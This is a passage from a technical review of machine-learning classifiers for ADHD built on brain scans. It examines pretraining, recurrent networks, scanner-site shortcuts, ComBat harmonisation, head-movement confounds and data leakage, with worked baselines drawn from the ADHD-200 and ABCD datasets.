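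Pretraining is more promising because it adds data from more people. A network first learns general patterns from thousands of scans, which don't need diagnoses, and a small classifier then uses what the network learned. In *CoFlu-Brain*, Sui, Xia and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on scans from 13,444 people. They repeatedly divided each scan's images into two random sets, calculated functional connectivity from each, and trained the network to predict its own summary of one set from the other. They then froze the network and trained a logistic classifier on its output. The classifier identified sex with 77% accuracy in one adult dataset but autism with only 56%.

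Results for ADHD are similarly weak. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frozen pretrained models on 696 people from ADHD-200, and accuracy ranged from 52.1 to 60.3%. The best model, which Ye and colleagues had built, predicted age in two other datasets with a correlation of 0.76, so what it had learned about brains was useful for predicting age but helped little in identifying ADHD.

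Even its first place for ADHD may be due to chance. The eight models averaged 56.1%, and their test participants came from a pool of about 278 people. If all eight had a true accuracy of 56.1% and made independent errors, we would expect the best to score about 60%.

These tests may understate what pretraining can achieve, because a frozen network cannot adapt to ADHD. Further training with diagnoses might improve the result, but it would again depend on a few hundred labelled people, so it would need the same checks for overfitting.

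### Whether recurrence suits the data

A recurrent network makes sense only if the order of its inputs contains useful information. The images in an fMRI scan have an order, but functional connectivity doesn't use it. Shuffling the images would leave the correlation between any two regions unchanged. A recurrent network could use patterns that functional connectivity misses, such as activity in one region that regularly follows activity in another. It can also handle scans of different lengths, while Riaz and colleagues had to leave out sites whose scans had fewer than 172 time points.

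There is some evidence that tracking changes in connectivity during a scan helps. When Ain and colleagues used a single average for the whole scan instead, balanced accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.1%, a difference of about ten people. But they had kept the best of several window lengths for the version that tracked changes, and changing the random starting weights made a bigger difference than switching to the average.

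Even if timing matters, recurrence may not be the best way to use it. In *Deep Learning Inductive Biases for fMRI Time Series Classification*, Khodabandehloo and Rajimehr (2025) trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers (networks that compare all parts of a sequence with each other) to identify people's sex from fMRI time series. Convolutional networks did best, whether people were resting or watching films. That result may not hold for ADHD, but it is a reason to include a convolutional network in any comparison.

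A row of phenotypic data is a different matter. At each step *t*, a plain recurrent layer calculates its output *h* from the new input *x* and its previous output:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

*W* and *U* are tables of weights, *b* is a constant, and tanh is a function that keeps each value between −1 and 1. If the network receives the whole row in one step, there is no previous output, so the *U* term is zero and the layer does exactly what a dense layer does. If it receives one column per step, the layer can carry information from earlier columns to later ones, but the order of the columns is arbitrary. Rehman and colleagues don't make clear which arrangement they used.

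They did get 99% after adding recurrent layers to dense ones, compared with 90% for a dense network alone. That difference is about 11 people, too many to dismiss as sampling luck, but it could come from differences in layer size, dropout or training rather than recurrence. Training was unstable in at least one of their models, the LSTM–GRU network, whose validation accuracy was 70% after 114 passes through the data and 87% after 120.

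Two shuffling tests would help settle the question:

- For a scan, shuffle the time points, using the same new order for every region, and retrain the network. If accuracy stays the same, the network was not benefiting from the order.
- For a table, put the columns in several different orders and retrain each time. Then replace the recurrent layers with dense layers that have a similar number of weights. If the scores stay about the same, recurrence adds nothing useful.

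Each version needs several random starts, or the natural variation between training runs could hide the answer.

### Comparing deep networks with simpler models

In fair comparisons so far, deep networks have had a small advantage or none. In the competition that produced the depression dataset, 49 teams reached 60 to 65% accuracy on a large independent test set. Flint and colleagues reported that deep networks trained on about 1,000 people did no better than simpler models.

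*Predicting Cognition from fMRI* (2025) compares deep networks with kernel ridge regression, an older method that bases each prediction on people with similar scans. A graph network, which treats brain regions as connected points, generally did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph network also received data on the brain's physical wiring, and this extra information could explain why it did better.

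*Moving Beyond Functional Connectivity* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for deep learning. It compares a new model, DeCI, with 17 existing ones on several brain-disorder datasets. Models designed for time series generally beat those that used correlations between brain regions, and DeCI had the highest AUC in seven of nine comparisons. A consistent advantage across datasets is much more convincing than an advantage on one. But developers tend to put more work into their own model than into its competitors, so an independent team should repeat the comparison and tune every model equally.

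Deep networks may also gain more as datasets grow. Ye and colleagues varied the number of pretraining scans from 2,585 to 63,401 and found that larger networks benefited more from additional data. With the same computing budget, using more data worked better than using a larger network on eight of 12 tasks, and the larger network was clearly better on none. This suggests that developers of deep-learning classifiers for ADHD should collect more scans before they add more layers.

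For a table with a few hundred rows, a logistic classifier and a set of decision trees are the right place to start. A network has to be more accurate than both on the same test participants, with the same inputs and a similar number of settings tried. Showing this takes more people than most ADHD studies have. If two models classify 20% of people differently and one is truly five percentage points more accurate, a study needs about 600 test participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public ADHD-200 test set has 171.

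## Checking whether the model recognises the site or scanner

Researchers usually get a larger sample by pooling scans from several clinics, but each clinic's data have site effects, which are features that depend on the location, the scanner and how staff collected the data. If the clinics also recruited different proportions of people with ADHD, a network can classify people better than chance by recognising the clinic, without learning anything about ADHD.

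### How a site marks its data

According to *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN*, the scanners and settings used for ADHD-200 differ in magnetic field strength (1.5 to 3 tesla), time between fMRI images (1.5 to 2.5 seconds) and the width of the points that make up an image (3.0 to 3.8 mm).

Scan length is an even plainer clue to the site. *Separated Channel Attention Convolutional Neural Network (SC-CNN-Attention) to Identify ADHD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists at most 78 images per scan at Oregon, 152 at Kennedy Krieger, 236 at Peking and 257 at NeuroIMAGE. A recurrent network that reads whole scans could separate these sites by length alone.

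Preprocessing can also leave signs of which site a scan came from. Many teams use Athena, a ready-made version of the ADHD-200 scans. Kim and Kwon (2025), in *Local Temporal Feature Enhanced Transformer with ROI-Rank Based Masking*, say that its pipeline processed the scans site by site. Any setting that changed between runs would affect the images.

Differences in recruitment are the hardest to correct, because the participants themselves differ between sites. Kim and Kwon's site table gives an average age of about 17 at NeuroIMAGE and 10 at Kennedy Krieger. Brains change a good deal between those ages, so the two groups would be easy to tell apart even after a perfect scanner correction. Scan-quality ratings can also reveal the site.

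### What the site alone can predict

Data from Brown and colleagues' 668 training participants show how much a site label helps predict an ADHD diagnosis. The study's percentages are precise enough to recover every count exactly.

| Site | Controls | ADHD | Share with ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 91 | 97 | 51.6% |
| Oregon | 36 | 28 | 43.8% |
| NeuroIMAGE | 22 | 16 | 42.1% |
| Peking | 116 | 78 | 40.2% |
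| Kennedy Krieger | 58 | 20 | 25.6% |
| Pittsburgh | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| Washington University | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 429 | 239 | 35.8% |

A program that uses only a person's site can reach an AUC of 0.69 on this dataset. It gives each person a score equal to the share of people with ADHD at their site. The AUC is calculated by comparing every person with ADHD with every control, counting a higher score for the person with ADHD as a win and a tie as half a win. Someone with ADHD from New York scores higher than the 338 controls from other sites and ties with the 91 from New York, which makes 383.5 wins out of 429. Adding up the wins for all 239 people with ADHD gives 70,831.5 out of 102,531 pairs, or 0.69.

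Much of that comes from the two sites with only controls. Without them the AUC is 0.59, still close to the results of the large brain-scan studies described earlier.

Accuracy is barely higher when a program uses the site to guess the diagnosis. Guessing the larger group at each site is right for 435 of the 668 people (65.1%), while calling everyone a control is right for 429 (64.2%). The two rules differ only at New York, the one site where more than half the participants have ADHD. But a program could instead flag everyone from sites where the proportion with ADHD is above the overall 35.8%. Without using any scans, it would correctly identify 92% of the people with ADHD and 38% of the controls, giving a balanced accuracy of 65%.

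The shortcut works differently on the 171 people in the public test set, because the share of people with ADHD at each site changed. It is 71% in the New York group and only 18% in the Oregon group, and four of the nine people from Pittsburgh have ADHD. The AUC of the site scores learned in training falls to 0.57, but accuracy looks much better than before. Labelling everyone from New York as having ADHD and everyone else as a control is correct for 111 people, or 65%, while labelling everyone a control is correct for 55%. Several published accuracies on this test set are between 67 and 70%, which means they classify only four to nine more people correctly than the New York rule.

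The no-scan model from the 2011 competition took the site as an input. A scan-based network does not, but it may be able to identify the site from the images.

Site can help predict ADHD even when a dataset has roughly equal numbers of children with and without the diagnosis. *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from 425 children in ABCD, 213 of them with ADHD. The share with ADHD ranged from 32% to 70% across the ten sites, so the same site-only calculation gives an AUC of 0.63.

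### What each kind of split can show

Whether a network can profit from recognising the site depends on how the developers divide the data.

| Split | Does recognising the site help? | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random, all sites mixed | Yes | The model works on new people from the same sites, if the sites keep recruiting the same mix |
| Balanced by site | Yes, reliably | The same, with less variation between folds |
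| Within one site | No | The model works at that site |
| Leave one site out | No, if each site is scored separately | The model works at a site it has never seen |

Brown and colleagues balanced their ten folds approximately for site, diagnosis and several other characteristics. This makes the folds comparable, but it also gives the test fold nearly the same proportion of ADHD at each site as the training folds. A model that recognises the site can still use that proportion to predict diagnosis in the test fold.

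Testing within one site removes the shortcut, since everyone has the same site, but it leaves a small sample. An alternative that allows a larger training sample is to train on all sites with an ordinary random split, then calculate the AUC separately for the test participants from each site. The site-only program above would score 0.5 at every site. A permutation test can similarly shuffle diagnoses only among people from the same site. This keeps each site's share of ADHD the same in the shuffled data, so the real score has to exceed what site alone can achieve.

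In a leave-one-site-out test, the developers train on all sites but one, test on the remaining site, and repeat this for every site. This test most closely resembles what happens when a new clinic installs the model. *PsyDrift* (2026), a study of autism scans, notes that random splits and left-out sites measure different things, so a paper may reasonably report both. It also warns against comparing an AUC averaged over sites with one calculated from everyone's pooled scores. Pooling compares people at different sites, so differences between sites can affect the result. If a new scanner raises all scores, the pooled AUC can change a lot while the ranking within each site stays the same.

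AUC cannot be calculated for a site with only controls, so *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN* reports only specificity when it holds out Pittsburgh or Washington University for testing. Training on these sites can also do harm, because the network learns to label any scan that resembles theirs as a control. Developers should at least report how the results change when they drop these sites from training.

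A model can fail a leave-one-site-out test for more than one reason. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI* (2026) used such a test to see whether IQ predicts head movement, and explains that failure is evidence against a single rule that works at every site, but does not prove that there is no relationship within each site. ADHD might affect scans in Peking and New York so differently that a model trained on one site's scans would not work on the other's. That would be scientifically interesting, but a clinic could not use the model without retraining it on local patients.

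Success has limits too. If children with ADHD move more in the scanner at every site, a network that detects movement will pass.

The split within the training data also matters. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) kept each site's data together in both the outer and inner loops of nested cross-validation, and fitted intensity corrections and scaling only on the outer training sites. This is sound because tuning on folds that mix sites would favour settings that help the network exploit the site.

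Kim and Kwon's network, a transformer that also receives phenotypic data, labelled 133 of the 171 public test participants (77.8%) correctly. This is well above the older results on this test set and 22 people better than the New York rule, so recognising New York cannot account for all of the network's accuracy. However, all six sites in the test set also supplied training data, so the result gives no estimate of accuracy at a new clinic. We also can't tell from the overall figure how well the network separates people with and without ADHD within each site.

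### Results on unseen ADHD-200 sites

Zhang and colleagues ran a leave-one-site-out test on the five ADHD-200 sites whose training data included people with and without ADHD. Their network uses convolutional layers to process the activity of 116 brain regions one at a time, then weighs the regions against each other. It averaged 68.6% accuracy.

That average needs a baseline for each site. The counts below come from the paper's site table, with Kennedy Krieger's ADHD count corrected from 35 to 25. The table lists 10 girls and 15 boys with ADHD there, and Kim and Kwon's counts also come to 25.

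| Left-out site | People | Larger group | Network's accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroIMAGE | 73 | 50.7% | 75.3% | 24.6 |
| Peking | 245 | 58.4% | 65.2% | 6.8 |
| Kennedy Krieger | 94 | 73.4% | 77.7% | 4.3 |
| New York University | 262 | 57.6% | 60.4% | 2.8 |
| Oregon | 113 | 61.9% | 64.4% | 2.5 |
| Average of the sites | | 60.4% | 68.6% | 8.2 |

The comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the network had no information about which group was larger at an unseen site. Still, most of the network's lead comes from the smallest site, NeuroIMAGE, and without it the average lead is about four points. Weighting the sites by size gives 66% for the network and 60% for the baseline.

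Zhang and colleagues also give a total of 1,019 people, more than the 973 in all of ADHD-200, so they may have counted some people once per scan. Leaving out entire sites has the advantage of keeping such repeats from appearing in both the training and test data. They describe no separate validation set, and they compared four versions of the network on the same left-out sites. The other three versions averaged 61 to 64%, including one with an LSTM layer at 63.6%.

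*Rhamba* (Pandey, Doodipala and colleagues, May 2026) is much more discouraging. It pretrained several networks on 1,041 scans from an autism dataset, then trained them further to recognise ADHD. Unlike the frozen pretrained networks discussed earlier, the whole network could adapt to the new task. The paper tested its own design, also called Rhamba, and two existing ones, SwiFT and NeuroSTORM.

| Network | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, unseen sites |
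|---|---|---|
| SwiFT | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| NeuroSTORM (three versions) | 0.65–0.68 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Rhamba | 0.70–0.71 (two selected versions) | Below 0.5 |

Over 105 training runs, Rhamba averaged 93.1% accuracy on its training data, 56.7% on the validation data used to choose the model, and 47.5% on the unseen site.

The site-only calculation suggests that the networks' mixed-site scores came from recognising the site. Pandey and colleagues used all 973 people and count 362 with ADHD and 611 controls, while the published diagnoses give the same number with ADHD but only 585 controls. The 26 extra controls match the number of people from Brown University whose diagnoses the organisers did not release, so those people appear to have been counted as controls. That would create another site with only controls. Kim and Kwon's site counts give a site-only AUC of about 0.72 with those 26 people included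 and 0.71 without them. None of the networks in the table clearly beats that, so these results are not evidence that the networks learned anything besides the site, though they may have.

This is strong evidence against these networks, though not against every scan-based model. Pandey and colleagues measured how well each brain lined up with a standard template, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scans averaged 0.94 in a schizophrenia dataset but only 0.62 in ADHD-200. They had excluded scans at or below 0.85 from pretraining but kept them in the ADHD test to reflect real clinical variation. Poor alignment could hide a real signal, particularly from a network that relies on each region being in a fixed place.

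By contrast, the best result shows no drop in accuracy at left-out sites. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN*, published in September 2026, describes a network that takes four maps of each brain, two of activity and two of anatomy. The network's accuracy on the same five left-out sites ranged from 73.4 to 79.7%, averaging 76.5%, slightly higher than the 74.8% it reached in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. Always guessing each site's larger group would average about 59% in this sample.

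It would be surprising if unseen sites were easier to classify than familiar ones, especially since the familiar ones include the two control-only sites. One possible explanation is how the developers chose when to stop training. In the five-fold test, they kept the version of the network that scored best on the fold they were testing. In the paper's training log, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 69.7% between two consecutive passes through the data while the AUC stayed at 0.78, so picking the best of up to 100 passes could add several points to the accuracy. If the developers did the same with the left-out sites, those scores are too high as well.

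That would not explain a gap of 17 points over the baseline, so the experiment is worth repeating. The developers could use one of the training sites to choose the stopping point, and report the AUC at each left-out site. Until then, Zhang and colleagues' 66 to 69% is a more cautious guide to what a good network might achieve at a new ADHD-200 site. Pandey and colleagues' results show that a network can easily do no better than guessing.

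### Unseen sites in ABCD

The other paper from May 2026 is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues built a network called CORE to classify children from unseen sites and tested it on the 425 ABCD children. In each round, they held out one site for testing and used two others to choose settings. CORE averaged an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 66.1%. Always guessing the larger group at each site would give an average accuracy of 59%.

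CORE starts by correcting functional connectivity for age, sex and head movement. The usual approach fits one correction to everybody, and Wang and colleagues prove that this can create a false difference between people with and without ADHD. The leftover error in the difference between the groups at a site is

(effect at this site − pooled effect) × (difference between the groups in the covariate)

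Suppose a connection strengthens by 0.06 per year of age at one site, but by 0.04 per year in the pooled data. If the children with ADHD at that site are on average a year younger than the others, correcting for age with the pooled estimate leaves their average connection strength 0.02 lower. A network could learn that difference even though it is unrelated to ADHD. CORE avoids this error by estimating the age effect separately at each training site. It then keeps connections whose difference between the groups is large enough and has the same direction at 75% or more of the training sites.

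CORE has no estimates for an unseen site, so it applies a weighted average of the corrections from the training sites, giving more weight to sites that agree with the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot remove the new site's own offset.

It is less clear how much of the 0.75 comes from this design. A basic graph network reached 0.72 on the same unseen sites, and the best earlier method reached 0.73. The standard error of CORE's average is about 0.024 across ten sites, roughly the size of its lead. CORE also came first on the autism and depression datasets in the paper, so its lead is less likely to be luck, although its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the other models. DeCI, the time-series model that had the highest AUC in most comparisons in *Moving Beyond Functional Connectivity*, came last here with 0.55, which suggests that a lead on familiar sites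 does not always carry over to unseen ones.

The sample probably matters more than the method. Even the basic graph network scored far above the AUC of 0.576 from ABCD imaging data mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues used 425 of nearly 12,000 participants, from ten sites with enough children in both groups, and this selection may have made the task easier. The sites are also unusually alike, since all the children were nine or ten and every scan had 383 images. The basic graph network did about as well on unseen sites (0.72) as on familiar ones (0.70). A clinic with an older scanner and teenage patients would be a harder test.

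### Adjusting the data with ComBat

Instead of building a special network, developers can try to remove site effects from the data beforehand. This is called harmonisation, and the best-known method is ComBat. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, write it out for functional connectivity. For one connection in one person at site *i*, the model is

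y = α + Xβ + γᵢ + δᵢε

Here *y* is the measured strength of the connection and α is its overall average. *X* holds characteristics whose effects the researcher wants to keep, such as age and sex, and β holds the sizes of those effects. The site adds a constant γᵢ and stretches the remaining variation ε by a factor δᵢ. ComBat estimates all of these and then reverses the two site effects:

adjusted y = (y − α − Xβ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + Xβ

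Suppose a girl's connection measures 0.50, and the model predicts α + Xβ = 0.30 for someone of her age and sex. If her site adds 0.10 and multiplies the remaining variation by 1.25, the adjusted value is (0.50 − 0.30 − 0.10)/1.25 + 0.30 = 0.38. ComBat estimates the site terms for all connections jointly, which makes the estimates for small sites more stable.

The estimates used to correct for site should come from the training participants only. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) cites eight studies that adjusted the entire dataset before splitting it. This mistake may do little damage by itself. In tests by Rosenblatt and colleagues, correcting for site on the training and test data together hardly changed the results.

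The problem becomes serious when *X* includes the diagnosis. Researchers include it to stop ComBat from removing the effect of the disorder, but the formula then needs each test person's diagnosis. Suppose two people at the same site have identical scans, but only one has ADHD. If the estimated effect of ADHD is −0.10 and δ is 1.25, the person with ADHD gets an adjusted value 0.02 lower than the control, entirely because of the label. A network could use such shifts across thousands of connections to predict the diagnosis. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so nobody would know which adjusted value to calculate. *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization* describes the practice as still common.

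Leaving the diagnosis out of *X* also causes a problem when the proportion of participants with ADHD differs between sites, because ComBat treats any difference between sites that *X* does not explain as unwanted. For example, two sites with identical scanners might each have 100 participants, with 80 having ADHD at the first site and 20 at the second. If ADHD lowers a connection by 0.10, the first site's average is 0.06 below the second's, and ComBat removes that gap as if the scanner had caused it. Across all 200 people, the difference between those with and without ADHD shrinks from 0.10 to 0.064. It would disappear completely if everyone at one site had ADHD and everyone at the other were a control.

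No formula can correct for that extreme case, because nothing in the data separates the effect of the scanner from the effect of ADHD. In the milder case, the full difference between the groups is still present within each site, so the remedy is to recruit both groups in similar proportions at every site, or at least to judge the model on comparisons within sites.

ComBat has no γ or δ for a wholly new site. Developers who run ComBat on all sites before leaving one out have already used data from the test site. To keep that site unseen, they can leave its scans unadjusted or apply an average correction, as CORE does. A clinic could also estimate its own γ and δ by first scanning a group of local people, whose diagnoses it would not need. This is legitimate if the developers report it and test on different people. But the local group should have about the same proportion of people with ADHD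 as the training data. If a specialist clinic scans only its own patients, ComBat will remove part of the ADHD effect along with the scanner effect.

A network may still recognise the site after harmonisation, because ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each connection separately and can leave site differences in how connections vary together. Developers can check by training the same network to predict the site from the adjusted scans, using only controls so that diagnosis cannot help. If it succeeds, the ADHD classifier could also be relying on site differences, and developers can find out only by calculating its results within each site or on sites left out of training.

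## Checking head movement, scan-quality ratings and personal characteristics

Testing a network on unseen sites keeps differences between scanners from inflating its accuracy, but not differences between the children. Compared with controls, people with ADHD on average move more in the scanner and have lower IQ scores, and more of them are male. Each is a confound, a variable related to both the inputs and the diagnosis that a model can use instead of signs of ADHD. Head movement is the hardest to deal with because restlessness is a symptom of ADHD, so a network can predict the diagnosis from movement without detecting any difference between brains.

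### How movement changes a scan

Software estimates how far the head moved between consecutive images in an fMRI scan. The average of these distances is the mean framewise displacement. In *Changes in MRI head motion across development*, Thomson, Loosley and colleagues (2024) cite typical values of 0.50 mm in middle childhood, 0.09 mm in adolescence and 0.05 mm in adulthood.

Even small head movements can affect scan data. Couvy-Duchesne, Ebejer and colleagues (2016) report in *Head Motion and Inattention/Hyperactivity Share Common Genetic Influences* that a movement can disturb the signal for up to ten seconds. Movement also tends to make nearby brain regions look more strongly connected and distant ones less so.

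Head movement can raise the measured correlation between neighbouring brain regions and lower it between distant ones. If two neighbouring regions have a true correlation of 0.20, and movement adds the same disturbance to both, with a quarter of the variance of the real activity, the measured correlation rises to (0.20 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.36. If movement instead adds unrelated disturbances of the same size to two distant regions with a true correlation of 0.40, the measured correlation falls to 0.40/1.25 = 0.32. A network could use such changes to separate restless children from still ones even if their brains were identical.

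Preprocessing software realigns the images and subtracts the estimated effects of movement, but some effects can remain. Eloyan and colleagues suspected this had happened in their winning competition entry, which combined four models. One model picked the 20 points in each person's scan where the signal varied most. These points were mostly at the edges of the brain and in cerebrospinal fluid, which suggested that the model was largely detecting movement. That model had the highest internal test score of the four and broke ties in the final vote. Another took 36 movement measurements as inputs.

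Movement also blurs structural scans, so software may draw the boundaries between tissues in the wrong place. *Multimethod investigation of the neurobiological basis of ADHD symptomatology in children* describes how technicians check for this in ABCD. They rate five faults in each scan's reconstruction, including movement, as none, mild, moderate or severe, and a scan fails if any fault is severe. A scan can therefore pass with moderate movement effects, even if the other four faults are also moderate.

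### How much more people with ADHD move

Thomson and colleagues scanned children in Melbourne up to three times between the ages of about 9 and 14. During fMRI, the 99 children with ADHD moved about 23% more than the 82 controls, after allowing for age, sex, medication and a scanner upgrade. (The percentage is calculated from their model of the logarithm of movement.) The difference was only about 5% in diffusion scans, which trace the brain's wiring. Movement decreased with age in both groups.

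Movement was a poor proxy for diagnosis in this study. Children who no longer met the criteria for ADHD still moved more than controls, so a network that detects movement would tend to classify them as having ADHD. Among the children with ADHD, symptom level had no significant effect on movement.

In a study of healthy young adults, most of them twins, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues found that head movement was weakly correlated with mothers' ratings of ADHD symptoms. In 627 people, the correlation was 0.17 for inattention and 0.16 for hyperactivity and impulsivity, so movement accounted for about 3% of the variation in each rating. By comparing identical and non-identical twins, they concluded that the relationship was mainly due to genetic influences common to movement and symptoms.

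Some samples show almost no difference in movement between people with ADHD and controls, and in one the difference is reversed. *Sex-related differences in adult attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder patients* found that controls moved about twice as much as patients. *Bayesian dynamical system analysis of the effects of methylphenidate in children* found no significant difference between controls and boys with ADHD who had taken a placebo. *Classification of drug-naive children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from typical development controls* (Rezaei, Zare and colleagues, 2022) found none in children from Peking.

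If movement follows a bell curve in each group, these averages and their standard deviations (SD) give the AUC of a program that uses nothing but movement:

AUC = Φ(difference between the averages / √(SD₁² + SD₂²))

| Sample | Controls | ADHD | AUC from movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 adults | 0.10 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.84, if the program flags stillness |
| 76 boys | 0.075 mm | 0.082 mm | 0.55 |
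| 112 Peking children | 0.143 mm | 0.152 mm | 0.55 |

A network trained on those adults could learn to treat stillness as a sign of ADHD, which would be wrong for most children. In both studies of children, the researchers had already excluded the most restless participants, so the two samples are less reassuring than they look.

### What the ADHD-200 quality columns record

Rehman and colleagues mistook one of the dataset's scan-quality columns, QC_Rest_4, for a measure of a person's "attention and concentration". Judging by its name, the column holds the quality rating of a fourth resting scan. According to *The ADHD-200 Consortium*, curators looked at the images and rated each scan usable or questionable. A scan could be rated questionable because of a scanner fault, even if the child concentrated perfectly.

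The mistake matters because QC_Rest_4 was among the most important inputs to the four-class network. A psychologist who believed the description would think the network had found an attention problem.

A quality rating can still help predict the diagnosis, but its direct connection with ADHD is weak. The 108 training participants whom Brown and colleagues removed because of questionable scans included 62 of the 491 controls (12.6%) and 46 of the 285 people with ADHD (16.1%). A program that labelled everyone they removed as having ADHD, and everyone else as a control, would have a balanced accuracy of about 52%. Even that small gap is uncertain, because none of the remaining 668 people has the hyperactive-impulsive presentation, and up to 11 of the 46 may have been removed for having it rather than for their scan quality.

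The ratings are much more closely tied to the site. Eloyan and colleagues report that 1% of people from Peking failed at least one quality check, compared with 6% from Kennedy Krieger, 34% from New York and 72% from Washington University. They attribute this to the sites' different policies on which data to release. Everyone from Washington University was a control, so a network could learn to treat a bad scan as a sign of not having ADHD.

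### How filled-in blanks can mark a site

QC_Rest_4 is blank for anyone who had fewer than four resting scans. Rehman and colleagues filled blanks with the column's average, which they consider suitable when values are missing at random. But if a site never ran a fourth scan, everyone from that site has a blank.

Suppose that 40 of the 473 people had a fourth scan, all at one site, and that curators marked 36 of the scans usable (1) and four questionable (0). The average is 0.9, so the other 433 people all get 0.9. A standard scaler, which Rehman and colleagues also used, then gives the column an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

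| Original entry | After filling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.9 | 0 |
| Usable | 1 | 1.15 |
| Questionable | 0 | −10.3 |

Any value other than 0 now identifies the site. If that site recruited only controls, the column identifies 40 controls with certainty.

The organisers' paper doesn't list the sites that ran a fourth scan, so it is unclear whether this happened with QC_Rest_4. The evidence is better for Full 2 IQ, another important input to the four-class network. Rehman and colleagues merged four subsets of the data without naming the sites, but their totals of 291 controls and 182 people with ADHD match the training records from Kennedy Krieger, New York, Oregon and Pittsburgh. No other four training sites add up to 473 people. Among them, only Pittsburgh supplied the Full 2 IQ scores that, as described earlier, mark a person as a control. Pittsburgh contributed 89 of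 the 291 controls, so the column would have identified nearly a third of them.

Developers can check for this by replacing each filled entry in the table with 1 and each blank with 0, then training a simple classifier on the result. If the classifier predicts the diagnosis better than guessing, the pattern of blanks contains information about it. They should then drop the columns responsible, or use only columns that every site filled in.

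### Sex, age and IQ

Sex alone predicts the diagnosis surprisingly well. These counts come from Brown and colleagues' 668 training participants, leaving out one person with ADHD whose sex is not recorded:

| | Diagnosed with ADHD | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Male, so flagged | 188 | 225 |
| Female, so cleared | 50 | 204 |

Flagging every male as having ADHD misses every girl with the condition, but it still gives a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 48%, for a balanced accuracy of 63%. On the 171 new people in the public test set, the rule's balanced accuracy is about 64%.

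A network that uses only scans may still be able to infer a person's sex. The pretrained network CoFlu-Brain, for example, identified sex in one adult dataset with 77% accuracy. If a network were equally accurate on ADHD-200 and flagged everyone it classified as male as having ADHD, its balanced accuracy would be about 57%, even though it used no information about ADHD itself. The organisers' paper mentions a similar concern from the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack, who asked whether scan-based models were detecting how such characteristics are reflected in the brain instead of detecting the disorder.

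This report earlier treated sex as a usable input because every clinic knows a patient's sex. It is still usable in a model that openly combines personal facts, but it is a confound when developers claim to have found a sign of ADHD in the brain. Sex may also be less useful in a clinic than in a dataset. If most of the children referred for assessment are boys, both among those who have ADHD and those who don't, flagging boys will do little to separate the two groups.

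IQ distinguishes people with ADHD from controls about as well as sex does, with an AUC of about 0.66 for Full 4 IQ in the same 668 people. The gap was larger in Rezaei and colleagues' sample, where controls had an average IQ of 118 and children with ADHD 104. If IQ follows a bell curve in each group, a cut-off between the two averages would label about 71% of these children correctly. The classifier they trained on functional connectivity labelled 78.2% correctly, only about eight more of the 112 children. It wasn't given IQ scores, but it could have benefited from the IQ gap if connectivity is related to IQ.

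Age is a weaker predictor, with an AUC of about 0.56. It still needs checking because younger children move more, so an age difference can add to a difference in movement.

### Excluding scans and matching groups

The simplest remedy for movement is to leave out the worst scans, but there is no agreed threshold. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues excluded people whose heads shifted more than 3 mm or turned more than 2 degrees, which removed only eight people. Rezaei and colleagues excluded children whose mean framewise displacement was above 0.3 mm. This limit and their other criteria, such as IQ and additional disorders, reduced the Peking sample from 245 children to 112.

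The people left out are unlikely to be a random selection. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues note that many studies excluded people with ADHD for gross movement more often than controls. Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, warn that scan quality is related to many characteristics of young participants, so removing poor scans can bias the results. The exclusions might remove the children with the most severe ADHD, although Thomson and colleagues found that symptom levels had no significant effect on movement, which is some evidence against this.

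Exclusions also make a classifier look more useful than it would be in a clinic. Suppose 30 of every 100 children referred to a clinic move too much for a usable scan, and the classifier labels 75% of the other 70 correctly. Only 52 or 53 of the 100 children would get a correct answer. Developers should report how many people they excluded from each group, and why.

A less wasteful method, called censoring or scrubbing, removes only the images taken around the time of a movement. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues say it produces fewer false findings than subtracting the estimated effects of movement. But it leaves restless children with shorter scans, and a recurrent network could use scan length as a clue to the diagnosis. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this by replacing the affected images with values interpolated from neighbouring images, but a network might learn to recognise the unusually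 smooth stretches.

Matching means choosing people with ADHD and controls who are alike in sex, age, IQ and movement. It prevents a model from using those variables and leaves the scans unaltered, but it shrinks the sample. Matching one-to-one on sex alone would leave 476 of Brown and colleagues' 668 participants, and each further variable would remove more. The matched groups may also be unusual, because controls who move as much as children with ADHD do not represent children in general.

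Readers should compare the group averages, because "no significant difference" does not mean that the groups match. With 56 people in each group, as in Rezaei and colleagues' study, a significance test would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two-thirds of the time.

### Subtracting the effect of a confound

Confound regression lets developers keep everyone. For each feature, they fit a line to the training participants:

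feature = a + b × movement

They then subtract the fitted value from each person's measurement, in both the training and test sets. The estimates of *a* and *b* should come from the training fold only, like everything else in preprocessing.

Subtracting the fitted effect of movement can remove real information about ADHD. Suppose a connection is 0.10 weaker in people with ADHD, who also move 0.10 mm more, but movement has no effect on the connection. If the groups are equal in size and movement has a standard deviation of 0.10 mm within each, a line fitted across both groups has a slope of −0.2 per mm. Subtracting it shrinks the real difference between the groups by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08. Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues object to treating movement only as noise in ADHD studies for this reason, though they acknowledge that ignoring it leads to false findings.

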